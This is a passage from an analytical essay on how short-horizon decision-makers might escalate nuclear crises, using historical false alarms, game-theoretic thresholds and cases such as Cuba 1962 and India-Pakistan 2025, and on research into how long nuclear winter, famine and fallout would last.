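| None yet | 0.001% | 1% |
| Satellite alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, radar shows nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Satellite alarm, radar shows missiles | 91% | 99.99% |

In a crisis, if radar detects no missiles, the chance that an attack is real falls from 91% to 9%, so the check is worth waiting for. In the 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, while the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. On those figures, waiting for radar to check a satellite warning would have taken ten minutes or more.

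The figures in the table hold only if the sensors fail independently. Screens that take their data from one computer can all be wrong at once, as the operators found in 1979. The figures also depend on the false-alarm rate. NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. At that rate, about one false alarm every 150 days, the crisis figure falls from 91% to 60%.

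Even 91% doesn't settle whether to fire. Let L be what a prompt launch saves if the attack is real, and W the harm it does if the alarm is false. Launching is better than waiting only if

P × L > (1 − P) × W

where P is the chance that the alarm is true. At 91% the odds are ten to one, so losing the silo missiles would have to be at least a tenth as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. A country with submarines at sea could reasonably deny that. But an agent whose goal horizon ends at midnight leaves out of W everything that the war would do from tomorrow on. Unless L shrinks as much, that agent would fire on weaker evidence than someone who counted the later years.

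### Whether the safeguards worked

Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, took the alarms of 1980 as evidence that people could catch computer errors. He warned the president to expect more false alerts but saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* likewise cites the Senate's investigation to dispute the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. The record partly supports this view. Nobody launched a missile in any of the four cases, and starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse. NORAD also learned from its mistakes. It sent up no fighters in June 1980 and afterwards changed the format of the faulty messages.

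But four false alarms that ended safely are weak evidence about a small risk. If every such alarm had a 10% chance of leading to a launch, all four would end safely about 66% of the time. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, counts the 1979 incident among the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. He also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape were avoiding harder questions about how they had designed the system.

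Podvig's doubts are about the people in the loop. Operators in June 1980 could see from the satellites and radars that no missiles were coming, but they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers and kept following their checklists. He suspects that an AI-generated display could be harder to overrule if the officers at headquarters didn't know how the AI had reached its assessment either. His evidence shows that the checks were slow and confused, but it doesn't show that anyone was close to ordering a launch, and the president never joined the conference.

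Brown's assurance also covered only the American side. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, which the Americans would then see. An official would not rule out such a chain reaction and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

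## How short-term choices escalate a nuclear crisis

Two countries with reason to fear each other could set off such a chain reaction even without faulty equipment. Premise 3 holds that a catastrophic act is sometimes the best way to achieve a short-horizon goal. That sounds unlikely for governments, because almost all of them would prefer any kind of peace to a nuclear war. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) compares such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which even surrender is better than a collision. Neither government should start the war if both are minimally rational and keep control of their actions.

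Jervis found it hard to see how a third world war could begin unless one side decided that war was inevitable and close. Having ruled out peace, that side would be choosing between striking first and being struck first.

### The first-strike threshold

Suppose a leader rates the harm of striking first at 60, of being struck first at 100, and of peace at 0. Let p be the chance that the enemy will strike if the leader waits. The expected harm of waiting is then 100p, so striking first looks better once p passes 60%.

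Those figures cover only the fighting. Suppose the war also causes 200 in later harm, such as hunger in the following years, no matter who starts it. The expected harm is then 260 from striking and 300p from waiting, so the threshold is 260 ÷ 300, or about 87%.

| What the leader counts | Cost of striking | Average cost of waiting | Strikes if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fighting only | 60 | 100p | 60% |
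| After-effects of 200 as well | 260 | 300p | 87% |
| After-effects of 1,000 as well | 1,060 | 1,100p | 96% |

A leader who sees a 70% chance of attack would therefore fire if he cared only about this week, and hold back if he also counted the years after it. The advantage of going first is 40 in every row, but the after-effects make it much worse to start a war that would not otherwise have happened.

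Counting the after-effects doesn't always make a leader more cautious. If he believed that his own strike would destroy enough enemy weapons to halve the after-effects, he would compare 160 with 300p and strike once he put the chance of being attacked at 53%, a lower threshold than that of the leader who ignored them. A leader who was certain of being attacked would strike in every row of the table.

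The economist Thomas Schelling gives a general form of this rule in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960). As with launch on warning, a leader weighs the odds of an attack against the losses from the two possible mistakes. In the example, wrongly attacking loses 60 and wrongly holding back loses 40 (100 minus 60), so the threshold for attacking is odds of 60 to 40. Including the after-effects raises it to 260 to 40.

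### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling asks how the chance of an attack can rise when neither side wants a war. He imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he guesses that the burglar expects him to.

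Schelling used a simple game to test whether small suspicions feed on each other until they become large ones, and found that they don't. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if the other side surprises it, and 0 if both attack. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality, and both sides know these chances. The table gives the first side's average result when its own chance of such an attack is 20%.

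| Chance that the second side attacks when it shouldn't | First side plans to hold back | First side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.14 | 0.10 |

At 20%, the first side does better by holding back, and the mutual fear adds nothing to the risk of error. Above 50%, it does better by attacking. The second side can work this out, so it attacks too, and both get 0. The danger in this game therefore stays at the original chance of error until one side crosses the threshold, and then war becomes certain.

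Real governments don't know each other's chances of error, and Schelling allowed that people might attack merely because a situation feels explosive. Still, the game implies that a country can gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed, because the other side then has less to fear. Schelling thought a country should pay to improve its enemy's warning system if it could. He compared the two countries to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on one vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

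Missiles hidden at sea reduce the advantage of striking first. Jervis cautions that command centres and communications are easier to destroy than the weapons, so leaders might still see some advantage in striking first.

### Making danger on purpose

Leaders who want to avoid war sometimes create a risk of one to get their way. Schelling gives the example of two people in a boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe him. The threat is much more convincing if he starts rocking the boat, because it might then tip over without him deciding to drown anybody.

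Schelling described threats that leave something to chance. In the purest version, a government would start a machine that spins a roulette wheel every day, begins a war if the wrong number comes up, and keeps running until the enemy complies. Real governments can get much the same effect by sending troops into a disputed area, because they can't fully predict their own decisions in a crisis. Those decisions may depend on who is in the room or which studies the staff have finished. Schelling therefore saw the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite his best efforts, rather than a cliff edge where he can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

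Schelling considered a tactic that creates a 1% risk of disaster for each week the enemy refuses to comply. The total risk is about 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year. A leader who counts only the present week compares 1% with the chance that the enemy gives in that week, and may make the same choice every week. Schelling thought the tactic made sense only if the enemy could comply soon enough to keep the total risk tolerable, which a leader can check only by looking beyond the present week.

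### Kahn's ladder

The strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965), described a crisis as a ladder. The ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), and runs from a diplomatic disagreement to all-out nuclear war. In passages that the Hudson Institute collected from his books, Kahn calls the ladder a convenient list of options. He thought many paths led from a small crisis to general war, and that countries didn't have to follow any of them to the end.

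Kahn observed that either side could usually win at its current level of escalation by increasing its effort, provided that the other side did not do the same. Fear of the other side's reaction is therefore the main deterrent to escalating further. If that reaction will come only after a leader's goal horizon ends, he gets the benefit of escalating and ignores its main danger.

Kahn thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was clearer than any other limit once a war had started. Two or three uses would weaken it, and people can seldom restore a tradition they have broken. He thought it would be "extremely shortsighted and imprudent" for the United States to cross the line for tactical convenience. Much of the harm would come in later crises, when other countries felt freer to use their own nuclear weapons.

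Schelling and Kahn disagreed about how a war might escalate. Schelling stressed what governments can't control, whereas Kahn considered annihilation by accident unlikely and worried more that countries would choose to escalate. Kahn expected leaders with reliable command systems to be extremely cautious after a first nuclear exchange. According to Prospect, he still wrote in 1960 as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, and the Cuban Missile Crisis then suggested that governments could manage it. But no nuclear weapon exploded in battle during that crisis, so it is weak evidence of how leaders would behave after one had. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises Kahn and his contemporaries for relying on rational choice, which might be scarce after a nuclear attack.

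### The gamble of the losing side

People take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Jervis gives an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Offered $10 for certain or a 20% chance of $55, most people take the $10. But if they must choose between losing $10 for certain and a 20% chance of losing $55, most take the gamble, even though it loses $11 on average.

A leader who has just suffered a setback may risk a much larger war to recover what he lost, because he compares his position with the one he held before the setback. Both sides can feel they are losing if each compares the present with a different date. A leader who believes an attack is almost certain may strike first for a small chance of escaping unharmed, even if the average result is worse than that of waiting.

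The commander would take the gamble even without this psychological quirk because, given his goal, even a 1% chance of winning tonight is better than certain defeat.

Some leaders have gambled because they cared about the distant future. According to Jervis, Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they believed their position would weaken over time. Japan's leaders in 1941 could have avoided war only by giving up their domination of China, which they thought would sacrifice their country's survival. A longer goal horizon would not have restrained these leaders, and might have made the gamble more attractive.

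Fear of loss can also hold a leader back from striking. If he thinks a strike would certainly bring retaliation, but waiting might avoid war altogether, then waiting is the gamble that could avoid any loss.

A leader's decisions in a crisis depend heavily on how likely he thinks an attack is. Jervis (1968) argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to fit new information to what they already believe. In an experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colour for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. A leader who expects an attack may take an ambiguous troop movement for the start of one.

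Jervis did not think this always irrational, because someone with good evidence that a rival is aggressive should distrust its friendly gestures. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself. Jervis criticised scholars who explained the Cold War as a spiral of mutual misperception for assuming, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union acted out of fear. If they were wrong, reassuring Moscow might have encouraged it to demand more.

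### Cuba, 1962

American officials discovered Soviet missile bases in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, prepared forces for an attack and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Jervis explains that the discovery surprised the Americans partly because they had assumed Moscow understood they would not tolerate such missiles. Soviet nuclear warheads had already reached the island on 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

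The blockade put both sides at risk of escalation because neither government could control every encounter at sea. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. Their crews endured extreme heat and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). On 31 October the US Navy forced one of the submarines to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

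The most dangerous encounter came on the night of 27 October, when the submarine B-59 surfaced with empty batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later recalled aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinding searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. The National Security Archive has pieced together what happened next from other submariners' accounts. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered an urgent dive. He called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

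Savitsky probably believed briefly that he was under attack, but whether he would have fired is unknown. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers: Annihilation narrowly averted*, but none of the men who reported the order witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his only known public account does not mention his own part. He said only that the captain could have ordered a dive and then used his weapons, and that within a couple of minutes it became clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. He may have been protecting the navy's reputation, since he resented the press reports, and the commanders' own report of December 1962 left the incident out.

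Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Jervis notes that Kennedy had put the chance of war at no more than 50%, and probably meant any armed conflict. On the figures in the example above, his estimate was below even the lower threshold for a first strike. Savitsky's estimate, if the accounts are right, was far above it, because he thought the war had already started. A crisis can therefore be less dangerous in the capitals than on a submarine whose captain doesn't know what the leaders are doing.

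### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Soviet planners had long feared that a real attack might start under cover of an exercise, and during this one Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, learned of the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. His restraint kept the two sides from reacting to each other's preparations, but he did not know then how alarmed the Soviets might be.

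Historians still disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that they had not expected an imminent attack, but a 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that the war scare is largely a myth. The aircraft on alert are evidence that some officers took precautions, but not that anyone in the Kremlin thought an attack more likely than not. A deliberate first strike would have required that belief even on the lower threshold.

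### India and Pakistan, 2025

On 22 April 2025, attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck what it called terrorist sites there. The two countries then exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until 10 May. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls this their most severe military confrontation since the 1971 war. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence since the 1999 Kargil War. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count it as the sixth militarised crisis since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

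Each of India's responses to a major attack has gone further than the last. South Asian Voices (2025) lists a mobilisation in 2001, raids across the dividing line in Kashmir in 2016 and an air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, before the much wider strikes of 2025. Strategists explain such behaviour by the *stability-instability paradox*, in which both sides feel freer to fight below the nuclear level if they are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons. Each crisis that ends safely can then make a slightly bolder step look reasonable in the next.

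India struck the Nur Khan air base, which is just over a mile from the body that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate", according to BusinessWorld. In the same article, the political scientist Christopher Clary warned that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended. That would be a misperception of the kind Jervis describes. But public statements are poor evidence of what leaders privately feared, and Dar had reasons to present retaliation as unavoidable.

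Accounts differ on what stopped the fighting. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives much of the diplomatic credit to the United States and adds that false information still obscures what happened. Bhatnagar's *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan* (2026) describes continuing disputes over the American role and over how many aircraft each side lost. BASIC emphasises "mutual confidence", meaning each side's trust that the other will not force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear war. A shared fear of nuclear war supports that trust.

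India and Pakistan have drawn different lessons, and *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how their rival accounts could shape the next crisis. Both countries are seeking better drones, aircraft and air defences. Al Jazeera reports an argument from *Foreign Affairs* that precise weapons may be less likely than a ground war to lead to deliberate nuclear use, but that new targets and systems make unintended use more likely.

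### Deterrence and the long peace

Defenders of deterrence can point out that leaders stepped back in all three cases. The threat of retaliation can restrain even a myopic leader, because missiles that arrive within the hour fall inside almost any goal horizon. The threat fails if the leader doesn't care about what the missiles would destroy, or thinks they are coming anyway.

Leaders also refrain because of a norm against nuclear use, which political scientists call the nuclear taboo. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a record Schelling later discussed in "An Astonishing Sixty Years". The norm does less to restrain a leader with a short horizon, because much of its value lies in preventing later wars. Kahn worried that it might also weaken deterrence. He argued that if Western countries refused for long enough to consider using nuclear weapons, they might neglect their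 forces and tempt an opponent to strike first.

Like the four false alarms that ended safely, some eighty years without nuclear war make a high risk unlikely but can't distinguish between low ones. If the risk were the same every year and each year were independent, the figures would be:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
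|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Someone who thought in 1945 that the annual risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should still give the 1% figure about a one-in-three chance of being right, even after eight decades without such a war. At 1% a year, nuclear war would be far more likely over the next century than at 0.1%.

Defenders reply that the yearly risk has not been constant, because leaders learn. Kahn used to ask audiences what a president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. Around 1960, most expected him to launch a massive response without first contacting Moscow. By 1965, an overwhelming majority suggested that he use the hotline, the direct link the two governments had set up after the Cuban crisis. These answers are evidence about audiences, not presidents, but they suggest that expectations can change quickly.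 Leaders can also forget what they learned, or learn the wrong lesson, as the growing strikes in South Asia suggest.

Defenders of nuclear deterrence also reply that critics should count the wars that didn't happen. Two world wars began between 1901 and 1945, a rate of about 4.4% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without another would be only about 3%. Something probably changed after 1945, but it's unclear from the record whether the cause was nuclear weapons, trade, alliances or the memory of the last war.

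Suppose, in the defenders' favour, that deterrence prevented every world war that would have occurred at the old rate. If it also created a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, it reduced expected harm only if a nuclear war would be less than 4.4 times as bad as a world war. At a 0.1% yearly risk, the threshold rises to 44 times. Whether deterrence reduced expected harm therefore depends heavily on how much harm a nuclear war would do after the fighting stopped.

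## How long the effects of a nuclear war would last

The blast and heat of a nuclear war would do most of their damage on the first day. Much of the harm in later years would depend on smoke from burning cities. Soot that rose above the rain clouds could stay up for years, dimming sunlight and ruining harvests in countries that had taken no part in the war. Scientists call this *nuclear winter*.

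Scientists first warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s, when the world had about 65,000 nuclear warheads. A 1985 study by the US National Research Council considered a war in which the superpowers exploded 25,100 warheads. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues simulated how the atmosphere and ocean together would respond to 50 or 150 million tonnes of smoke. They were the first to follow the effects for a full decade, according to *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015). In 2019, Brian Toon and colleagues studied a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan with 250 warheads.

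The US Congress commissioned *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The agency that maintains US warheads funded the work. The committee considered effects from weeks to decades after a war, but not radioactive fallout, which was outside its mandate. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate how any particular war would affect the climate. The report is useful mainly for its close examination of each step by which nuclear detonations could affect the food supply.

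The first half of that chain is a multiplication:

soot in the stratosphere = area burnt × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burnt × share of the soot that rises high enough

If each of the five factors could be double or half its best estimate, the result could be off by a factor of up to 32 in either direction. Errors often partly cancel, but the committee stresses that uncertainty builds up from one link to the next.

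### Warheads and targets

The committee proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model. The shares and total yields below follow from its list of warheads.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to urban areas | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exchange between major powers | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 815 megatons |
| Moderate exchange between major powers | 400 | 180 (45%) | 154 megatons |
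| Regional war | 150 | 20 (13%) | 3 megatons |
| Single "demonstration" | 1 | 0 | 0.02 megatons |

Cities hold a lot of fuel in a small area, so the number of urban explosions may affect soot more than the total number of explosions. The moderate war has a fifth as many warheads as the large one but nearly half as many urban explosions. The regional war has only 20 urban explosions, and its total yield is about an eighth of the 25 megatons that Toon and colleagues considered as an upper figure.

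These numbers are based on the assumptions that each side would use about half its weapons and would aim most of them at military targets outside cities. Nobody can measure either share in advance. The committee warns that the actual number of warheads used could be more than double the number in a scenario, or less than half of it.

### Fuel and fire

Only two nuclear attacks on cities have taken place, and they started very different fires. In Hiroshima, many fires merged into a firestorm, in which a single column of rising hot air draws in wind from all sides and the fuel inside burns almost completely. The fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter as much area as the one in Hiroshima. According to the National Academies, the usual explanations are that Nagasaki had less fuel and more firebreaks, and that its hills shielded some of the city from the heat.

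A modern city might burn differently from either. Builders now use different materials, and fire safety has improved, though firefighters might have no water or passable roads after an attack. The blast can blow out flames, but it can also break open buildings and start new fires. Rubble may smoulder rather than burn fiercely as a standing building would. The committee found that researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than in forests, and that existing fire models can't capture most of these effects.

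The amount and type of soot are also uncertain. Smoke contains black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly, and organic carbon, which absorbs less. Nobody knows the proportions that a burning modern city would produce.

### How high the smoke rises

In the lower atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove most smoke within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and 16 to 18 km up at the equator, is too dry for rain to wash smoke out. Soot can therefore stay in the air for a week or for years, depending on how high it rises.

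Measurements from wartime fires are sparse. After the incendiary bombing of Hamburg in 1943, the smoke reached an estimated 9 to 12 km. Smoke can reach the stratosphere even if the fire's heat doesn't carry it all the way, because sunlight can warm dark particles and make the air around them rise. This happened after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when satellites tracked smoke rising from 14 to 30 km between January and March.

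About a million tonnes of smoke from the Australian fires reached the stratosphere. The committee estimates that this was roughly a quarter of the particles the fires produced, with an error almost as large as the estimate.

The wildfires are good evidence that smoke can lift itself, but they also cast doubt on some simulations of nuclear war. Black carbon made up only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke. Most of the smoke stayed below 22 km, and it warmed the surrounding air by less than 4°C. Some simulations treat the smoke from a nuclear war as pure black carbon, in which case it warms parts of the stratosphere by up to 80°C and rises much higher. If real city smoke contained more organic matter, it would probably rise less and fall out sooner.

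Leaving out the organic matter can also make a forecast too mild. In one simulation, adding 15 million tonnes of it to 5 million tonnes of black carbon increased the loss of sunlight in the first year by about 75%. Correcting for the organic matter could therefore make a forecast milder or more severe.

### The dispute over soot

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues modelled a regional war and concluded that only about 0.8 million tonnes of black carbon would enter the stratosphere. Earlier researchers had commonly assumed that such a war would put 5 million tonnes into the upper atmosphere. Robock, Toon and others criticised the study the next year, and Reisner's group replied. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes the continuing argument.

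Much of the difference comes from where each group starts its calculation. Many earlier studies placed the smoke just below the stratosphere and let sunlight lift it from there. Reisner's group also simulated the fire and the rising smoke, so some of the soot never reached that height. Simulating the fire is more complete, but the result depends on choices about the city, the fuel and the weather.

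| Question | Answer that puts more soot in the stratosphere | Answer that puts less |
|---|---|---|
| What burns? | Dense city districts | Suburbs and places with little fuel |
| What does the blast do to buildings? | They burn quickly | They collapse and burn slowly |
| What is the weather like? | Moist air and little wind | Dry air and strong wind |
| What is in the smoke? | Mostly black carbon | Mostly organic carbon |

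Water vapour in moist air releases heat as it condenses, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. Clouds can also wash some of the smoke out as it rises.

The two groups disagree much less about what happens afterwards. In models that include a full ocean, the same 5 million tonnes of black carbon lowers the Earth's average temperature by about 1.4°C at most. The National Academies' comparison of these simulations includes a result from Reisner's group. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations share much of their code. Still, it means better studies of urban fires could settle more of the dispute than further climate simulations.

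The committee did not say which side was right. It mainly recommended projects in which several groups run the same scenario through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. When the study was released, committee members said that only the larger nuclear exchanges would be likely to have global effects through the stratosphere, and that the effects of smaller ones would depend on the circumstances, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

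The United Nations is also studying the question, for the first time since 1988. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* announced a panel of 21 experts, whose task includes studying fallout, which the American committee left out. The panel consulted governments and scientists in New York in April 2026 (Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026)). Its report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

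### From time aloft to duration

Suppose that soot leaves the stratosphere at a constant rate and that the average particle stays there for T years. The share left after t years is then

share left = exp(−t/T)

Let T be the number of years after which about 37% of the particles remain in the atmosphere. For volcanic particles, T is about 2 years, based on measurements. For 5 million tonnes of black carbon, the National Academies found that T was 2 to 3 years in the E3SM model and about 8 years in the WACCM model.

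| Average time aloft | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (volcanic particles, measured) | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | 4.6 years |
| 2.5 years (E3SM, middle of its range) | 67% | 14% | 2% | 5.8 years |
| 8 years (WACCM) | 88% | 54% | 29% | 18.4 years |

The models differ little over the first year but greatly after ten years. The total sunlight blocked over the years is proportional to T, so the same soot would block about three times as much with WACCM's value of T as with E3SM's.

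More soot lengthens the effects less than one might expect. The time until the soot falls from a starting amount M to some tolerable amount m is

t = T × ln(M/m)

Doubling M therefore adds only 0.69 × T to the duration, which is 1.7 years if T is 2.5 years and 5.5 years if T is 8. Twice as much soot could make the first summers far worse but prolong the effects by only a couple of years.

The formula is a simplification, because a large amount of soot heats the stratosphere, which changes how long the soot stays there. The soot also declines at a constant rate in some simulations. In the simulations the committee reviewed, the loss of sunlight is distinguishable from normal variation for about 7 to 10 years. Some soot may remain after that, but too little to have a distinguishable effect.

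### Cooling, ozone and the oceans

The land would cool before the oceans. In simulations of a regional war, air temperatures begin to fall one to three months after the fighting, and the cooling spreads across the northern continents within six to nine months. The cooling peaks after two to four years because the oceans lose heat slowly.

Farming regions can cool by much more than the average of 1.4°C. After 5 million tonnes of black carbon, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cools by 1.5 to 5°C in summer and 2 to 8°C in winter. By the committee's rule of thumb of 0.27°C per million tonnes, Reisner's 0.8 million tonnes would lower the global average by only about 0.2°C.

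The rule stops working for much larger amounts of soot. Once soot has blocked most of the sunlight, adding more makes little difference, and the curve the committee fitted to the simulations levels off at roughly 10°C of cooling. Speakers at the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, noted that the worst scenarios would cool the Earth more than the last ice age did at its coldest.

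Robock and Toon's results led to the idea of *self-assured destruction*, in which a country that fired its whole arsenal would destroy itself through the resulting nuclear winter, even if no one retaliated. This ought to deter any leader who believes it and cares about next year, but not the commander, because the cooling starts weeks after his goal horizon ends.

Some effects would arrive even later. Hot smoke speeds up reactions that destroy ozone, the gas that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In a simulation of a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot, the Earth lost up to 75% of its ozone. But soot also blocks ultraviolet light, so the extra radiation reached the ground only about eight years after the war, too late to be noticed by a leader who looked five years ahead. Radiation then stayed 10–20% above normal for about four years.

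*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) used simulations of this kind and estimated thousands of additional deaths even after a regional war. This is far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine.

The ocean would recover last. In one simulation with 5 million tonnes of soot, the top 100 metres cooled by up to 0.6°C and stayed cooler for at least a decade, while the deep ocean was still cooling after 25 years. Some researchers have suggested that a very large war could start an ice age lasting a century or more, as spreading snow and sea ice reflected sunlight. The committee treats such results cautiously because estimates of the ocean's response rely on a single model.

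### Harvests, trade and famine

Crops can fail with far less cooling than it would take to keep fields frozen all summer. Cooler air shortens the growing season and usually brings less rain, and dimmer light slows growth. Most research on crops and climate has examined gradual warming, and the National Academies caution that scientists can't simply reverse those results to predict the effects of sudden cooling. Fishing would be a poor substitute for farming, because the plankton at the bottom of the food chain would also lose light.

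*Extinction of the human species* reports the best-known estimate of famine deaths, by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). They estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The review contrasts these figures with the milder outcomes that follow from Reisner's lower soot estimate. If the soot never reaches the stratosphere, there is no nuclear winter to cause a famine on this scale.

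Even if Xia and colleagues were right about the soot, the number of deaths would depend on what people did. Governments could ration food, feed grain to people instead of livestock and plant crops that tolerate cold. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examined whether people could eat a balanced diet after 150 million tonnes of soot by relying on foods that don't need much sunlight. Providing such a diet would still require working factories, transport and trade. Governments could also worsen shortages by banning exports, and countries that ate their stored grain in the first year would have none left for the coldest years.

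New Zealand shows how much the effects could vary between countries. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* draws on Xia's work to give crop yields there of 92% and 39% of normal. It matches the higher yield to a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot and the lower to one that produces 5 million, but it must have swapped the two by mistake. The smaller war would therefore reduce New Zealand's yields by about 8% and the larger one by about 61%.

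A country can also run short of food without any cooling. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* includes a scenario with no nuclear winter in which New Zealand loses all its foreign trade. Farms depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, which often come from abroad. Reisner's result weakens the case for global famine through cold and darkness, but it doesn't show that food supplies would survive the war.

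### Fallout

Radioactive particles settle on a different timescale from soot. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil and debris, and the heaviest particles fall nearby. According to the National Academies, particles wider than about 0.03 mm come down within hours, while those much smaller than 0.01 mm can stay in the air for more than a day and travel far. The weapons tests of the 1950s and 1960s spread strontium-90 around the world this way, and the amount on the ground did not peak until the 1970s.

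A nuclear explosion produces much less local fallout if its fireball doesn't touch the ground. In the committee's large scenario, 1,080 of the 2,000 warheads explode at or near the surface, so fallout could be severe in and downwind of the target areas. The committee did not estimate the deaths, so its conclusions about the effects of nuclear war are incomplete.

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

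The evidence that nuclear war would lead to mass death, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction differs greatly for each outcome, although people often discuss the three as one.

A large nuclear war on cities would cause mass death through blast, heat and radiation, even without a nuclear winter. Futurum's *Fire and ice*, an educational article about a project that models nuclear war, states that explosions in cities could directly kill hundreds of millions of people. A war confined to remote military sites would kill far fewer. Premise 2 holds for nuclear war whichever side is right about the smoke, because the deaths are irreversible.

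The dispute over soot matters more for judging whether deterrence reduces expected harm. The earlier limits were 4.4 world wars at a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war and 44 at 0.1%. If the two world wars killed an average of about 45 million people each, these limits are about 200 million and 2 billion deaths. Direct deaths could plausibly exceed the first limit, but only something like the famine Xia modeled would exceed the second.

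Collapse would mean that governments, industry and trade stopped working across much of the world and took generations to recover. The National Academies describe how failures in finance, communications and supply chains could spread far beyond the countries at war. They add that the same connections could help countries recover, since places with food and working factories could send aid. Collapse is a serious possibility after a large exchange, particularly with a long nuclear winter. Any precise probability would be a guess, because nobody has a tested model of how societies would behave after such a war.

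Extinction has the weakest support. *Extinction of the human species* describes it as unlikely that a nuclear war would directly kill everyone. Even 5 billion deaths would leave around 3 billion people alive, and in the simulations the southern continents cool less than the northern ones. Extinction would require that no group anywhere could feed itself through the worst decade and raise children afterwards. The war might also contribute to extinction indirectly, by leaving the survivors less able to withstand a later disaster such as a pandemic.

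## How a released pathogen spreads and persists
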